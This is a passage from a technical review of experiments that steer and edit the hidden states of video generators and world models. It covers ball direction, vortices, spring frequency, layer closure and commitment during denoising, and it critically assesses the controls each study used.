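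Subtracting the difference smoothed out existing vortices, and adding it created vortices in smooth flow. The second result matters more because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change could also have kept a flow smooth. A diffusion vector obtained in the same way blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids. Another vector, from simulations sampled at different frame rates, made vortices form earlier or later.

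The "single direction" was often a large set of vectors, though. The full difference has one vector for every position and time step, so it can contain the outline of a typical vortex. Subtracting it from a smooth flow inverted the pressure pattern, although reducing vorticity should have flattened it. Averaging the difference over positions and times gives a single vector. Its effects were more natural but weaker, and the vortex was smaller and less well formed even at a higher steering strength.

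The averaged vector also worked outside the flows it came from. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, it turned drifting spots into spirals. But when a flow was far from forming vortices on its own, Fear and colleagues had to steer so strongly that the velocity and pressure fields became unphysical. They judged the results by eye and reported no comparison with random vectors, so we can't easily tell how specific the effects are to this vector.

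Joseph and colleagues contrast their finding with Walrus and suggest that a model's training data and objective determine whether it has compact physical variables. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to support this. Vorticity, diffusion and speed each range from low to high, while heading is circular. The Walrus vectors came from differences of means and the V-JEPA 2 directions from probe weights. The Walrus researchers also examined the predicted flow, which can change even if a separate probe would still read the old value from the edited layer. Steering a ball's speed in V-JEPA 2 with a difference of means and measuring the change in the predictor's output would give a closer comparison.

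## Changing the motion in a generated video

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether steering can change the direction of a rolling ball in videos from Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, the three generators they had probed. They chose seeds (the numbers that fix a generator's starting noise) that produce a ball rolling left without steering. They tried to make the ball roll right by pushing the hidden states along a probe direction.

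### One vector for every token

The steering direction comes from an unpooled ridge probe for rolling direction, which has a separate weight vector for each token. Wan turns a clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels into 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 tokens, so the steering direction consists of 32,760 vectors, one for each patch of space and time.

The edit rotates each token's hidden state h part of the way towards its own vector d, using spherical linear interpolation (slerp):

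h → [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] h + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] d,

where θ is the angle between h and d. With α = 0 the state stays as it is, and with α = 1 it becomes d. If h and d are perpendicular, as unrelated vectors in so many dimensions nearly are, α = 0.25 gives 0.92h + 0.38d, a turn of 22.5°. If h and d have the same length, the result has that length too, whereas adding a perpendicular vector always makes the state longer.

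Kneifl and colleagues applied the edit after a single layer and only in the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, when the video is still mostly noise. The prompt described a purple ball, seen from above, rolling on a wooden floor and out of the frame at the left or right edge.

A tracking program used a segmentation network to locate the ball in sampled frames of each generated video, then classified the ball's path as left, right or unclassified. A path counted only if the network found the ball without a gap for at least 30 percent of the clip and at least 70 percent of the movements between frames matched the path's overall direction.

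### How often the ball changed direction

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited layer (number of layers) | 21 (40) | 3 (42) | 16 (57) |
| Strength α | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Push to the right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt names the right edge: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Reversed push: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed push: ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

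For the prompt comparison, the researchers changed "left or right edge" to "right edge" and did not edit the hidden states. The new wording is a weak instruction in a long description, so a more emphatic prompt might have turned the ball more often.

Kneifl and colleagues report using 52 seeds for every model. Some of the rates, such as 1.7 percent, don't correspond to a whole number of clips out of 52, so a few comparisons may have used a different number. With about 50 clips, a rate of 45 percent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The lead over the prompt in Wan could therefore be due to chance, but the leads in the other two models are too large for that. The edited layer differs from model to model, which suggests the researchers tried several. If they chose the layer using the same seeds, the rates for the push to the right are somewhat too high.

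The reversed push rotates the states towards −d, which should keep the ball rolling left. The ball rolled right in none of about 50 clips, so the true rate of rightward rolls is probably below 6 percent. A push that only scrambled the ball's direction would have sent some balls to the right.

However, the reversed push also left many clips without a clear leftward roll, although every ball had rolled left before the edit. These clips were unclassified, a category that covers damaged videos, vertical motion and clips in which new objects appear. Some may be undamaged, for example because a ball that rolls left faster leaves the frame sooner, perhaps before the program has enough frames to classify its motion. But in Open-Sora two thirds of the clips were unclassified, which suggests that the edit was close to the strongest possible without damaging the video.

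This damage makes it hard to compare the models. If the push to the right made as many clips unusable as the reversed push did, 31 of every 33 usable clips in Open-Sora would show a ball rolling right, compared with 35 of 50 in CogVideoX and 45 of 77 in Wan. Open-Sora's direction would then be the most effective, whereas Kneifl and colleagues consider it the least effective. Knowing the share of unclassified clips after the push to the right would settle which ranking is correct.

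### The missing control

Kneifl and colleagues report no test with a random direction of the same strength. Such a test would show how much damage any rotation of this size causes, and how often steering along a random direction turns the ball. Steering with a per-token probe fitted to shuffled direction labels would be a stricter control.

The stricter control matters because of how ridge regression builds its weights. Setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives

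w = (1/λ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) xᵢ.

The weights are a sum of the training videos' standardised hidden states, each multiplied by the probe's error on that video. Because the penalty pulls predictions towards the mean, videos of balls rolling right are mostly added to the sum and those of balls rolling left are mostly subtracted. Each token keeps its own vector, so the sum also reflects where the balls were at each moment. Balls that roll right tend to end up on the right side of the frame.

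The edit may therefore insert traces of a ball along a typical rightward path instead of changing a variable that represents direction. Fear and colleagues had a similar problem with Walrus, where the full set of difference vectors could contain the outline of a typical vortex. An experimenter could start the ball far from the centre, where a typical path would no longer fit, and test whether the same vectors still turn it.

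### Why averaged directions read well but steer badly

Kneifl and colleagues also tried a pooled direction, which comes from a probe on the average of all tokens and is the same at every position. In Wan, such probes predict the ball's rolling direction with an R² of 0.85, but weak pushes along the pooled direction had no clear effect, and strong ones ruined the video without turning the ball.

The researchers' explanation is that the ball occupies very few tokens. Suppose that k of n tokens need the same change u and the others need none. The average change is (k/n)u. Applied to all n tokens, it has a total squared length of

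n (k/n)² ‖u‖² = (k²/n) ‖u‖²,

compared with k‖u‖² for the original changes. Averaging keeps only the fraction k/n. In one contrast between clips with different motion, Kneifl and colleagues measured a fraction of about 3 percent.

The push would have to be about 33 times stronger to give the ball's tokens the full change, and every floor token would then receive the full change too. The researchers found that the picture smeared, or the whole view panned, before the ball's own motion changed. Averaging is less of a problem for reading, because a probe can use large weights to amplify a small but consistent difference.

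When the contrast is between leftward and rightward motion, averaging over tokens also removes most of the information about the ball's position. Tokens on the right contain the ball more often when it rolls right, and tokens on the left contain it more often when it rolls left. These differences have opposite signs, so they largely cancel, and the average should be closer to a general signal for rightward motion.

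The pooled direction's failure is some evidence that the per-token edit depends partly on position, but it isn't decisive because the pooled edit also changed thousands of floor tokens. If every part of the picture carries a signal for rightward motion, we would expect roughly what happened, which is that the view pans. Checking whether it pans in the direction of the push would show whether the model responds to the pooled vector as a motion signal.

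Kneifl and colleagues suspect that extreme values in a few coordinates at certain tokens add to the difficulty. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) edited such a coordinate in a smaller Wan model, and the effect on video quality depended on the choice of tokens.

One remedy would be to steer only the ball's tokens, using a probe fitted to them. But the experimenter would need to know where the ball will be while the video is still noise, and Kneifl and colleagues leave that problem open. *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026) steers inside a predicted mask of the moving object, so editing only one object may be feasible.

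The researchers could steer only direction, because no other variable had a usable per-token probe, and they only changed it from left to right. Setting the ball's heading to a chosen angle, or its speed to a chosen value, would be much better evidence that a generator's motion variables are writable.

### Damaging one layer at a time

The choice of layer may matter as much as the choice of tokens. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of a generator at a time to measure how much each layer affects the plausibility of the generated videos.

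For the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, they started from the noise they had recovered for 180 plausible IntPhys films by running the sampler backwards. They generated every video once without interference and once for each of the 30 layers, adding noise to that layer's output at every denoising step:

h → h + α s ε.

Here s is the standard deviation of the numbers in a token's hidden state, ε is a vector of random numbers with standard deviation 1, and α is 0.5.

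To score a generated video, they ran the sampler backwards to the halfway point and applied their plausibility probes to the hidden states there. The score is the probe's output for "impossible" minus its output for "possible". A layer's effect is the average rise in this score compared with the undisturbed video.

| Model | Most readable layer (number of layers) | Layers where noise had the most effect |
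|---|---|---|
| Wan, 1.3B | 22 (30) | 0 to 8, with a peak at 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 21 (30) | The first few |
| LTX-2B | 17 (28) | Early and late layers |

The most readable layers are not the most sensitive ones, so Esmati and colleagues infer that the models establish physical structure early and that it becomes easiest to read later.

The experiment alone can't establish that the early layers have a special role in plausibility. Noise added to an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it may spoil textures, shapes and motion alike. The researchers scored only plausibility, so they can't rule out that the early layers matter more for everything. The scores also came from a probe trained on clean films with built-in violations, which could misclassify a distorted picture as an impossible event. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their score may inherit the probe's biases.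 Scoring the same videos for something unrelated to physics, such as the objects' colours, would show whether the effect is specific to plausibility.

Random noise also barely overlaps with any single direction, so adding it at layer 22 could have little effect even if Wan relies heavily on the plausibility direction there. Removing that direction during generation would test this more directly.

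The same kind of noise could provide much of the control that the steering experiment lacks. With α = 0.5, the noise is about half as long as the hidden state and turns it by roughly 27°, compared with 22° to 25° for a steering edit when the state starts perpendicular to its target. Kneifl and colleagues could add noise of this strength at the layers and steps they steered, then use their tracker to count how many balls change direction and how many clips become unclassifiable.

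### Moving objects in small world models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Several researchers have tried to change the position of an object in small world models.

In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli edited LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter model that, like V-JEPA, predicts representations instead of pixels. In the scene, viewed from above, a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. To measure the effect of each edit on ten test frames, orikabeli used five small networks trained to read the arm's position and the block's position and angle from the encoder's output.

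Steering along a ridge direction moved the arm's measured position by 60 to 340 pixels, and the scene still looked coherent when another small network turned the edited states into pictures. Steering with a difference of means moved the target only about twice as much as everything else. In the AXBENCH tests on language models, however, the difference of means steered better than the probe. The tests on LeWorldModel may favour ridge directions, because the readouts used in them, like a ridge probe, were trained to predict positions from the hidden states.

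None of the methods moved the block without moving the arm nearly as far. orikabeli attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it. That is plausible, but the readouts may have learned the same correlation and estimated the arm's position partly from the block's. The post proposes training on scenes where the arm and the block are placed independently, which would help separate the two.

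The block's horizontal position was readable in the first of the encoder's 12 layers, with an R² of 0.73, but edits became selective only around layer 10. This could be because a vector added early passes through many more layers before reaching the readouts than one added near the end of the encoder. The edited states never went through LeWorldModel's predictor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would predict a different future.

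In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied IRIS, a model that predicts the next frames of Atari games. Zhang shifted its hidden states along probe directions for the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout, and measured how the model's own predictions changed. Larger shifts changed the predicted probabilities more, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang concluded that IRIS uses these directions.

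Zhang measured only how much the output changed, not whether the predicted ball or paddle moved to the intended place, and reports no comparison with random directions. The paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. It could also mean that the paddle direction overlaps more with directions that the output is sensitive to.

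A model without images provides better evidence that a position can be written into hidden states. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan, which predicts the taxi's next turn. They shifted the position encoded in its hidden states to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the predicted turn would reach the destination from there. It did in at least one scene for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but the test measures the model's own next move, which can be checked against the street map.

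Beckmann and colleagues also found a plane in the hidden states where the bearing from the taxi to its destination forms a circle. They built the plane from differences of means for 16 groups of bearings. Setting the bearing in this plane made the taxi follow the chosen direction for 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1°. Joseph and colleagues needed dozens of probe directions to change the heading that a probe reads from V-JEPA 2. Changing the taxi's bearing took only two dimensions, but the taxi model is a different kind of network and receives its moves as compass directions.

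Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* that a position edit can be misleading without controls. Their recurrent network receives the positions and velocities of two colliding balls as noisy numbers. They edited its hidden state once to shift a ball by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units, let the network predict the next 12 steps, and compared the predicted path with a simulation of the shifted ball.

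The edit met the accuracy requirement at all three distances in each of three separately trained networks, but so did a random edit of the same length and leaving the hidden state unchanged. The requirement was evidently too loose to distinguish the shifted path from the original. Edits to a ball's velocity did pass the controls in networks of the same design, where random edits of the same length failed every time.

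## When an edit can still change the outcome: causal writability in a spring experiment

A generator that produces the wrong motion may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it but not used it. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published an experiment designed to distinguish these failures. They trained a generator on 2,048 simulated videos of a mass sliding back and forth on a spring. In half the videos, the mass was red and oscillated slowly, at 2.2 to 3.0 radians per second (one cycle every two to three seconds). In the other half, it was blue and oscillated fast, at 5.2 to 6.4 radians per second (roughly one cycle per second).

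A model can fit these videos equally well by continuing the motion in the frames it receives or by making every red mass slow and every blue mass fast. The two rules give different results only for combinations that never occurred in training, such as a red mass moving fast, so Wang and colleagues used those as test clips.

### Colour against observed motion

The model receives 65 frames and generates the next 64. For most experiments, the researchers replaced the first 57 frames with plain background, leaving eight frames of motion. In those frames, a fast mass completes about a third of a cycle and a slow one about a seventh. A tracking program finds the mass in each generated frame and fits a sine wave to its positions, which gives the frequency ω of the generated motion.

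Across three training runs with different random seeds, 67 of 192 clips with conflicting colours continued at the frequency that went with the colour. Changing only the mass's colour to purple returned 50 of these 67 to the observed frequency. This shows that the model can often infer the right motion from eight frames, but a strong colour can override that inference.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, found a similar preference in small generators trained on moving shapes. One model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests with the colours swapped, it changed the object's shape to match its colour right after the given frames. Colour also took priority over speed. However, these models received only three frames of motion, which is little evidence compared with a visible colour.

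In the spring model, motion also affects colour. When the colour was ambiguous, fast motion made the generated mass bluer and slow motion made it redder. The model seems to have learned to pair red with slow motion and blue with fast motion, and to complete whichever pair the given frames favour.

### Copying hidden states from a matched clip

For every conflicting clip, Wang and colleagues also ran an aligned one. It had the same observed motion, the same position and velocity in the last observed frame, and the same starting noise, but the mass had the colour that went with its motion in training. They kept the pairs in which the aligned video continued at the observed frequency and the conflicting video switched to the other one. The edit is the difference between the hidden states of the two runs after the same layer,

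d = h(aligned) − h(conflicting),

which they added to the conflicting run. It changes only the tokens of the observed frames, after one chosen layer, in every denoising pass.

Adding the whole difference replaces the conflicting run's states with those of the aligned run, which Makelov and colleagues call activation patching. Kneifl and colleagues had steered generators along probe directions, but this experiment uses no probe, so a success does not show whether a probe direction can write motion.

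The recovery score compares three frequencies:

R = (ω_edited − ω_conflicting) / (ω_aligned − ω_conflicting).

Take an invented example. The observed frames show a red mass moving fast, but the unedited video continues at 2.6 radians per second. The blue version of the clip continues at 5.8, and the edited video reaches 5.5. Then

R = (5.5 − 2.6) / (5.8 − 2.6) = 2.9 / 3.2 = 0.91.

A score of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means it made the motion match that of the aligned video. Wang and colleagues count an edit as successful if R lies between 0.75 and 1.25, which in this example covers frequencies from 5.0 to 6.6. This range is wider than the band of fast frequencies in the training videos, so some successful edits produce a frequency that never occurred in training.

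### Four coordinates from position and velocity

The full difference contains a vector of 1,152 numbers for each of the 1,088 observed-frame tokens, about 1.25 million in all. To test whether all of them were necessary for the edit, Wang and colleagues computed the principal components of the differences from one set of clips. On new clips, keeping only the part of the difference along the first four components worked nearly as well as using the full difference.

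Such an edit still requires a run of the aligned clip. To do without it, they predicted the four coordinates from the state of the mass in the last observed frame. A mass on a spring has position and velocity

x = A cos θ and v = −Aω sin θ,

where A is the amplitude and the phase θ is the point the mass has reached in its cycle. Position and velocity therefore determine the phase:

θ = atan2(−v/ω, x).

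A mass with ω = 5.8 that is 0.10 units to the right of its resting point and moving left at 0.58 units per second has the phase atan2(0.10, 0.10) = 45°. The predicted value of each coordinate is

z = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ,

with one set of coefficients for edits towards fast motion and another for edits towards slow motion.

The table gives the share of new clips on which each kind of edit succeeded. The last column is stricter and counts only videos whose frequency falls within the training band. A dash marks a combination with no reported figure.

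| Edit | R from 0.75 to 1.25, three runs | R from 0.75 to 1.25, fifteen runs | In the training band, fifteen runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 92.4% | 90.2% | 75.3% |
| Difference along four components | 87.8% | – | – |
| Four coordinates predicted from phase | 85.9% | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Average difference, the same for every clip | – | 58.2% | 47.6% |

The average difference keeps all 1.25 million numbers but does much worse than four numbers fitted to the clip. As with the headings in V-JEPA 2, the right edit depends on the state the object is already in. But the prediction relies on the experimenter to supply the true frequency, which the phase formula requires, and to decide whether to push towards fast or slow.

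The predicted edits even transferred between the models from the three runs, after a rescaling and rotation of the four coordinates fitted on separate clips. Typical recovery scores were 0.94 to 0.99. How often the models followed the observed motion varied by model, from 51 to 73 percent of clips covering the full range of colours. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models share a physical solution but differ in how much their later layers use it.

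### Did the edit write motion or colour?

The two clips of a pair show the same motion and differ only in colour, so before the first layer the full edit only repaints the mass and makes the edited run identical to the aligned one. After a few layers, the difference between the two runs contains whatever the model has computed from the colour, which may include an expected frequency. An edit that turned "red" into "blue" inside the model would restore fast motion through the same shortcut that caused the error.

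The generated videos fit this explanation, because edits towards fast motion also turn the mass bluer. The link with position and velocity does not rule it out. The tokens that cover the mass depend on where it was during the last eight frames, and so on its phase, which means the effect of an edit that only repainted the mass would also vary with phase.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits follow the pairings of colour and motion in the training data. A cleaner edit would come from two clips with the same colour but different speeds. If that edit changed the frequency and left the mass red, it would show that motion can be written separately from colour.

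A second experiment, with falling masses, has the same limitation. Red went with weak gravity and blue with strong gravity, in two ranges each 0.022 wide in the simulation's units. An edit with only two coordinates, predicted from the desired gravity, brought the fall to within 0.002 of the correct value in 61 of 64 clips. But the desired gravity was always the one in the observed frames, so the model could have taken the exact value from there. The colour changed along with the gravity in all 64 clips.

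The spring edits also always pushed towards the observed motion, and Wang and colleagues did not test frequencies between the two training bands. The experiment therefore shows that an edit can select one of two learned futures, but not that an experimenter can set the motion to any chosen value.

### Closure

To find out how deep in the network an edit can still change the finished motion, which they call causal writability, Wang and colleagues applied the full edit at 31 sites, one before the first layer and one after each of the 30 layers. At each site ℓ they measured

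W(ℓ) = share of failures with a valid edited video and 0.75 < R < 1.25,

where a failure is a conflicting clip that follows its colour although the aligned version follows the observed motion. Adding W up over the sites gives D, the average number of sites at which the edit works. If the edit repaired one clip at the first 8 sites and another at the first 12, and failed everywhere else, D would be 10.

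For a single clip, the edit typically works up to some layer and stops working within the next one or two. Wang and colleagues call this closure, and also commitment, but only with respect to the edit they tested.

With eight frames of motion, the last layer where at least 75 percent of edits towards fast motion succeeded was 3, 6 and 6 in the three runs, counting from 0. Models trained with all 65 frames visible stayed writable up to layers 16, 8 and 10. This comparison uses different clips for the two kinds of model because each model has its own failures. In a pendulum experiment that used the same clips for both, the longer view added 8 to 10.5 writable sites. With falling masses, edits worked reliably only up to layer 1.

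Closure probably happens because the future-frame tokens have already received the information they use from the observed frames. Consistent with this, *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* found that deeper layers paid little attention to earlier frames in a version of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan that generates one frame after another. When the researchers cut the last five of its 30 layers off from earlier frames, a short round of retraining restored video quality. If late layers hardly attend to earlier frames, changing those frames' tokens at that depth can have little effect.

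### How the motion reaches the future frames

Information from the observed frames can reach the future-frame tokens only through attention. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every token. For each token, the head then adds up the values, weighting each one according to how well its key matches that token's query.

Wang and colleagues made a successful edit at an early layer, then restored the queries, keys or values from the unedited run. Restoring the queries of the future-frame tokens changed R by less than 0.001. Restoring the keys and values of the observed-frame tokens lowered it by 0.93, nearly the whole effect. The edit therefore works by changing the keys and values that attention uses from the observed frames.

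The three models use different parts of this route. In one, most of the effect went through a single head's keys. In another, it was spread over keys and values, and in the third it went mainly through the values of one of the nine heads. Four coordinates can therefore transfer between models even when the effect passes through different parts of their attention heads.

To test whether information about the right motion survives closure, the researchers measured how far an early edit had moved the future-frame tokens towards their state in the aligned run:

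signal = (h_edited − h_conflicting) · (h_aligned − h_conflicting) / ‖h_aligned − h_conflicting‖².

The signal is 0 if the edit has no effect along this direction and 1 if it produces the full difference. It remained measurable through the last layer, including all the layers where a new edit to the observed frames would have failed. This is their evidence that the motion can still be detected in layers where editing it no longer changes the video.

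The measurement supports a narrower conclusion, because the signal comes from a run in which an early edit had already been made, at a layer where such edits change the video. We expect the future-frame tokens of that run to resemble those of the aligned run. To show that a motion is readable but no longer writable in an ordinary failure, one would fit a probe for the observed frequency and apply it to the unedited run after closure. The probe would probably succeed on the observed-frame tokens, since those frames show the mass moving fast, so testing it on the future-frame tokens would be more informative.

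### Amplifying one head

A failed edit may simply have been too weak at that depth. In the third model, Wang and colleagues went past closure to layer 9 and changed only the values that one head, number 8, computes from the observed frames:

V → V_conflicting + λ (V_edited − V_conflicting).

Here V_edited comes from a run with the edit predicted from phase, and λ is the gain. With λ = 1, the head receives the values it would have had after that edit. The table gives results for the same 48 failures, in which a red mass had been moving fast. "Between" means a frequency in the gap between the slow and fast bands, and "outside" means a frequency below or above both bands.

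| Edit | Observed motion restored | Still follows colour | Between | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference at layer 4 | 50.0% | 0% | 39.6% | 10.4% |
| Predicted edit at layer 4 | 43.8% | 0% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| One head at layer 9, λ = 8 | 56.3% | 0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |

With a gain of 8, the head restored the observed motion in 27 of the 48 clips, three more than the full difference did. That gap is too small to rank the two edits, and 8 was the best of the seven gains the researchers tried on these clips. At a gain of 16, the generated videos still oscillated cleanly, but most had frequencies outside both bands.

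The full difference had a low rate even though its median recovery score on the same clips was 1.00. This is probably because many of the aligned videos had frequencies near the edge of the fast band, so a slight shortfall put the edited video in the gap.

Wang and colleagues compared clips to check whether the eightfold change, which is far from anything the head normally computes, worked by disturbing the network. Recovery was greater in clips where the future-frame tokens moved further towards their state in the aligned run. Once they controlled for that movement, the overall size of the change had no relation to recovery (correlation −0.006). The experiment is good evidence that closure depends on the strength of the edit, but it covers one head in one of three models, and it doesn't show that this head alone determines the motion without amplification.

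### Commitment over denoising steps

Closure concerns depth within a single pass through the layers, but a generator can also settle on a motion during denoising. Several researchers have found that this happens early. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) had Wan 2.2 generate videos of a figure walking through a maze and decoded the model's estimate of the finished video at each step. After 5 of 40 steps, the areas of motion in the estimate were already 93 percent similar to those in the final video. Adding noise back and finishing the video again changed the route by at most 25 percent, compared with 68 percent for a new seed.

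Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* They tracked the attention between the video's tokens and the word "basketball" in the prompt. At first it was spread over several possible places for the ball in each frame, but by about the fifth of 50 steps it had settled on one. When they switched off a small group of attention heads that had settled early on the ball's path, the path collapsed.

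In the spring model, amplifying the head only in the early passes changed the hidden states but not the finished motion. Amplifying it only in the late passes restored the observed motion, though amplifying it in just five of them did not.

The findings are compatible because the maze and basketball videos show how early a path settles when nobody intervenes, and an edit may still change a settled path. The early edit to the spring model may have failed because the observed-frame tokens supplied the colour's motion again in every later pass. If so, steering only in the first steps, as Kneifl and colleagues did, works only in a model whose later passes do not undo the edit.

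### Which errors training corrects

Wang and colleagues tracked 15 models from 5,000 to 100,000 training steps. The share of clips that followed the observed motion rose from 52 to 60 percent, while D for the remaining failures fell from 10.88 to 9.55 sites. Part of the fall in D reflects selection, since training may remove the errors that are easiest to change. D fell by only 0.62 sites for 886 failures that persisted at every checkpoint.

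Writability at 5,000 steps also helped predict which errors would disappear. The researchers compared 157 failed clips that later models got right, at both 80,000 and 100,000 steps, with 953 that stayed wrong throughout. The first group was writable at 3.79 more sites on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.57 to 6.53). The difference remained after they accounted for the error in the generated frequency and the state of the mass at the last observed frame. Clips that switched back and forth between right and wrong are in neither group, so the prediction would probably be weaker for a failure picked at random.

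In *Lagged Coupling*, steering language models along directions that a probe could read had no clear effect beyond that of random directions in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. In the spring model, by contrast, edits worked from the first checkpoint the researchers examined. Those edits used paired differences instead of probes, but the models and tasks are too different to say how much of the contrast comes from that choice.

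The order of training made the largest difference to behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of the pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter Wan directly on the red and blue videos. They trained a second copy for 10,000 steps on grey masses, whose colour could not be used to predict speed, and then on the same red and blue videos. After each copy had trained for 10,000 steps on the red and blue videos, they tested both on 128 clips with conflicting colours. The first copy followed the observed motion in 9.4 percent of the clips and the second in 80.5 percent.

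The second copy had twice as much training on springs in total, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Further training on red and blue videos did not help the first copy, which had scored 11.7 percent after 2,000 steps.

The edits also worked in the pretrained model, with median recovery scores of 0.95 towards fast motion and 0.92 towards slow motion when the researchers predicted the edits from phase. Closure came between layers 12 and 13 in the copy trained directly and between layers 14 and 15 in the copy that began with grey masses. This two-layer shift is small compared with the change in behaviour, and it is based on 17 clips that both copies got wrong. During training, layers 13 and 14 closed and later reopened in 11 clips that the researchers followed across checkpoints.

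This model had learned from ordinary video, but its colour shortcut came from the artificial spring clips. In ordinary footage, cars tend to move faster on highways than on residential streets, so a generator could learn to infer a car's speed from the scenery. Wang and colleagues leave open whether shortcuts of that kind also reach a point after which an edit can no longer change the outcome.
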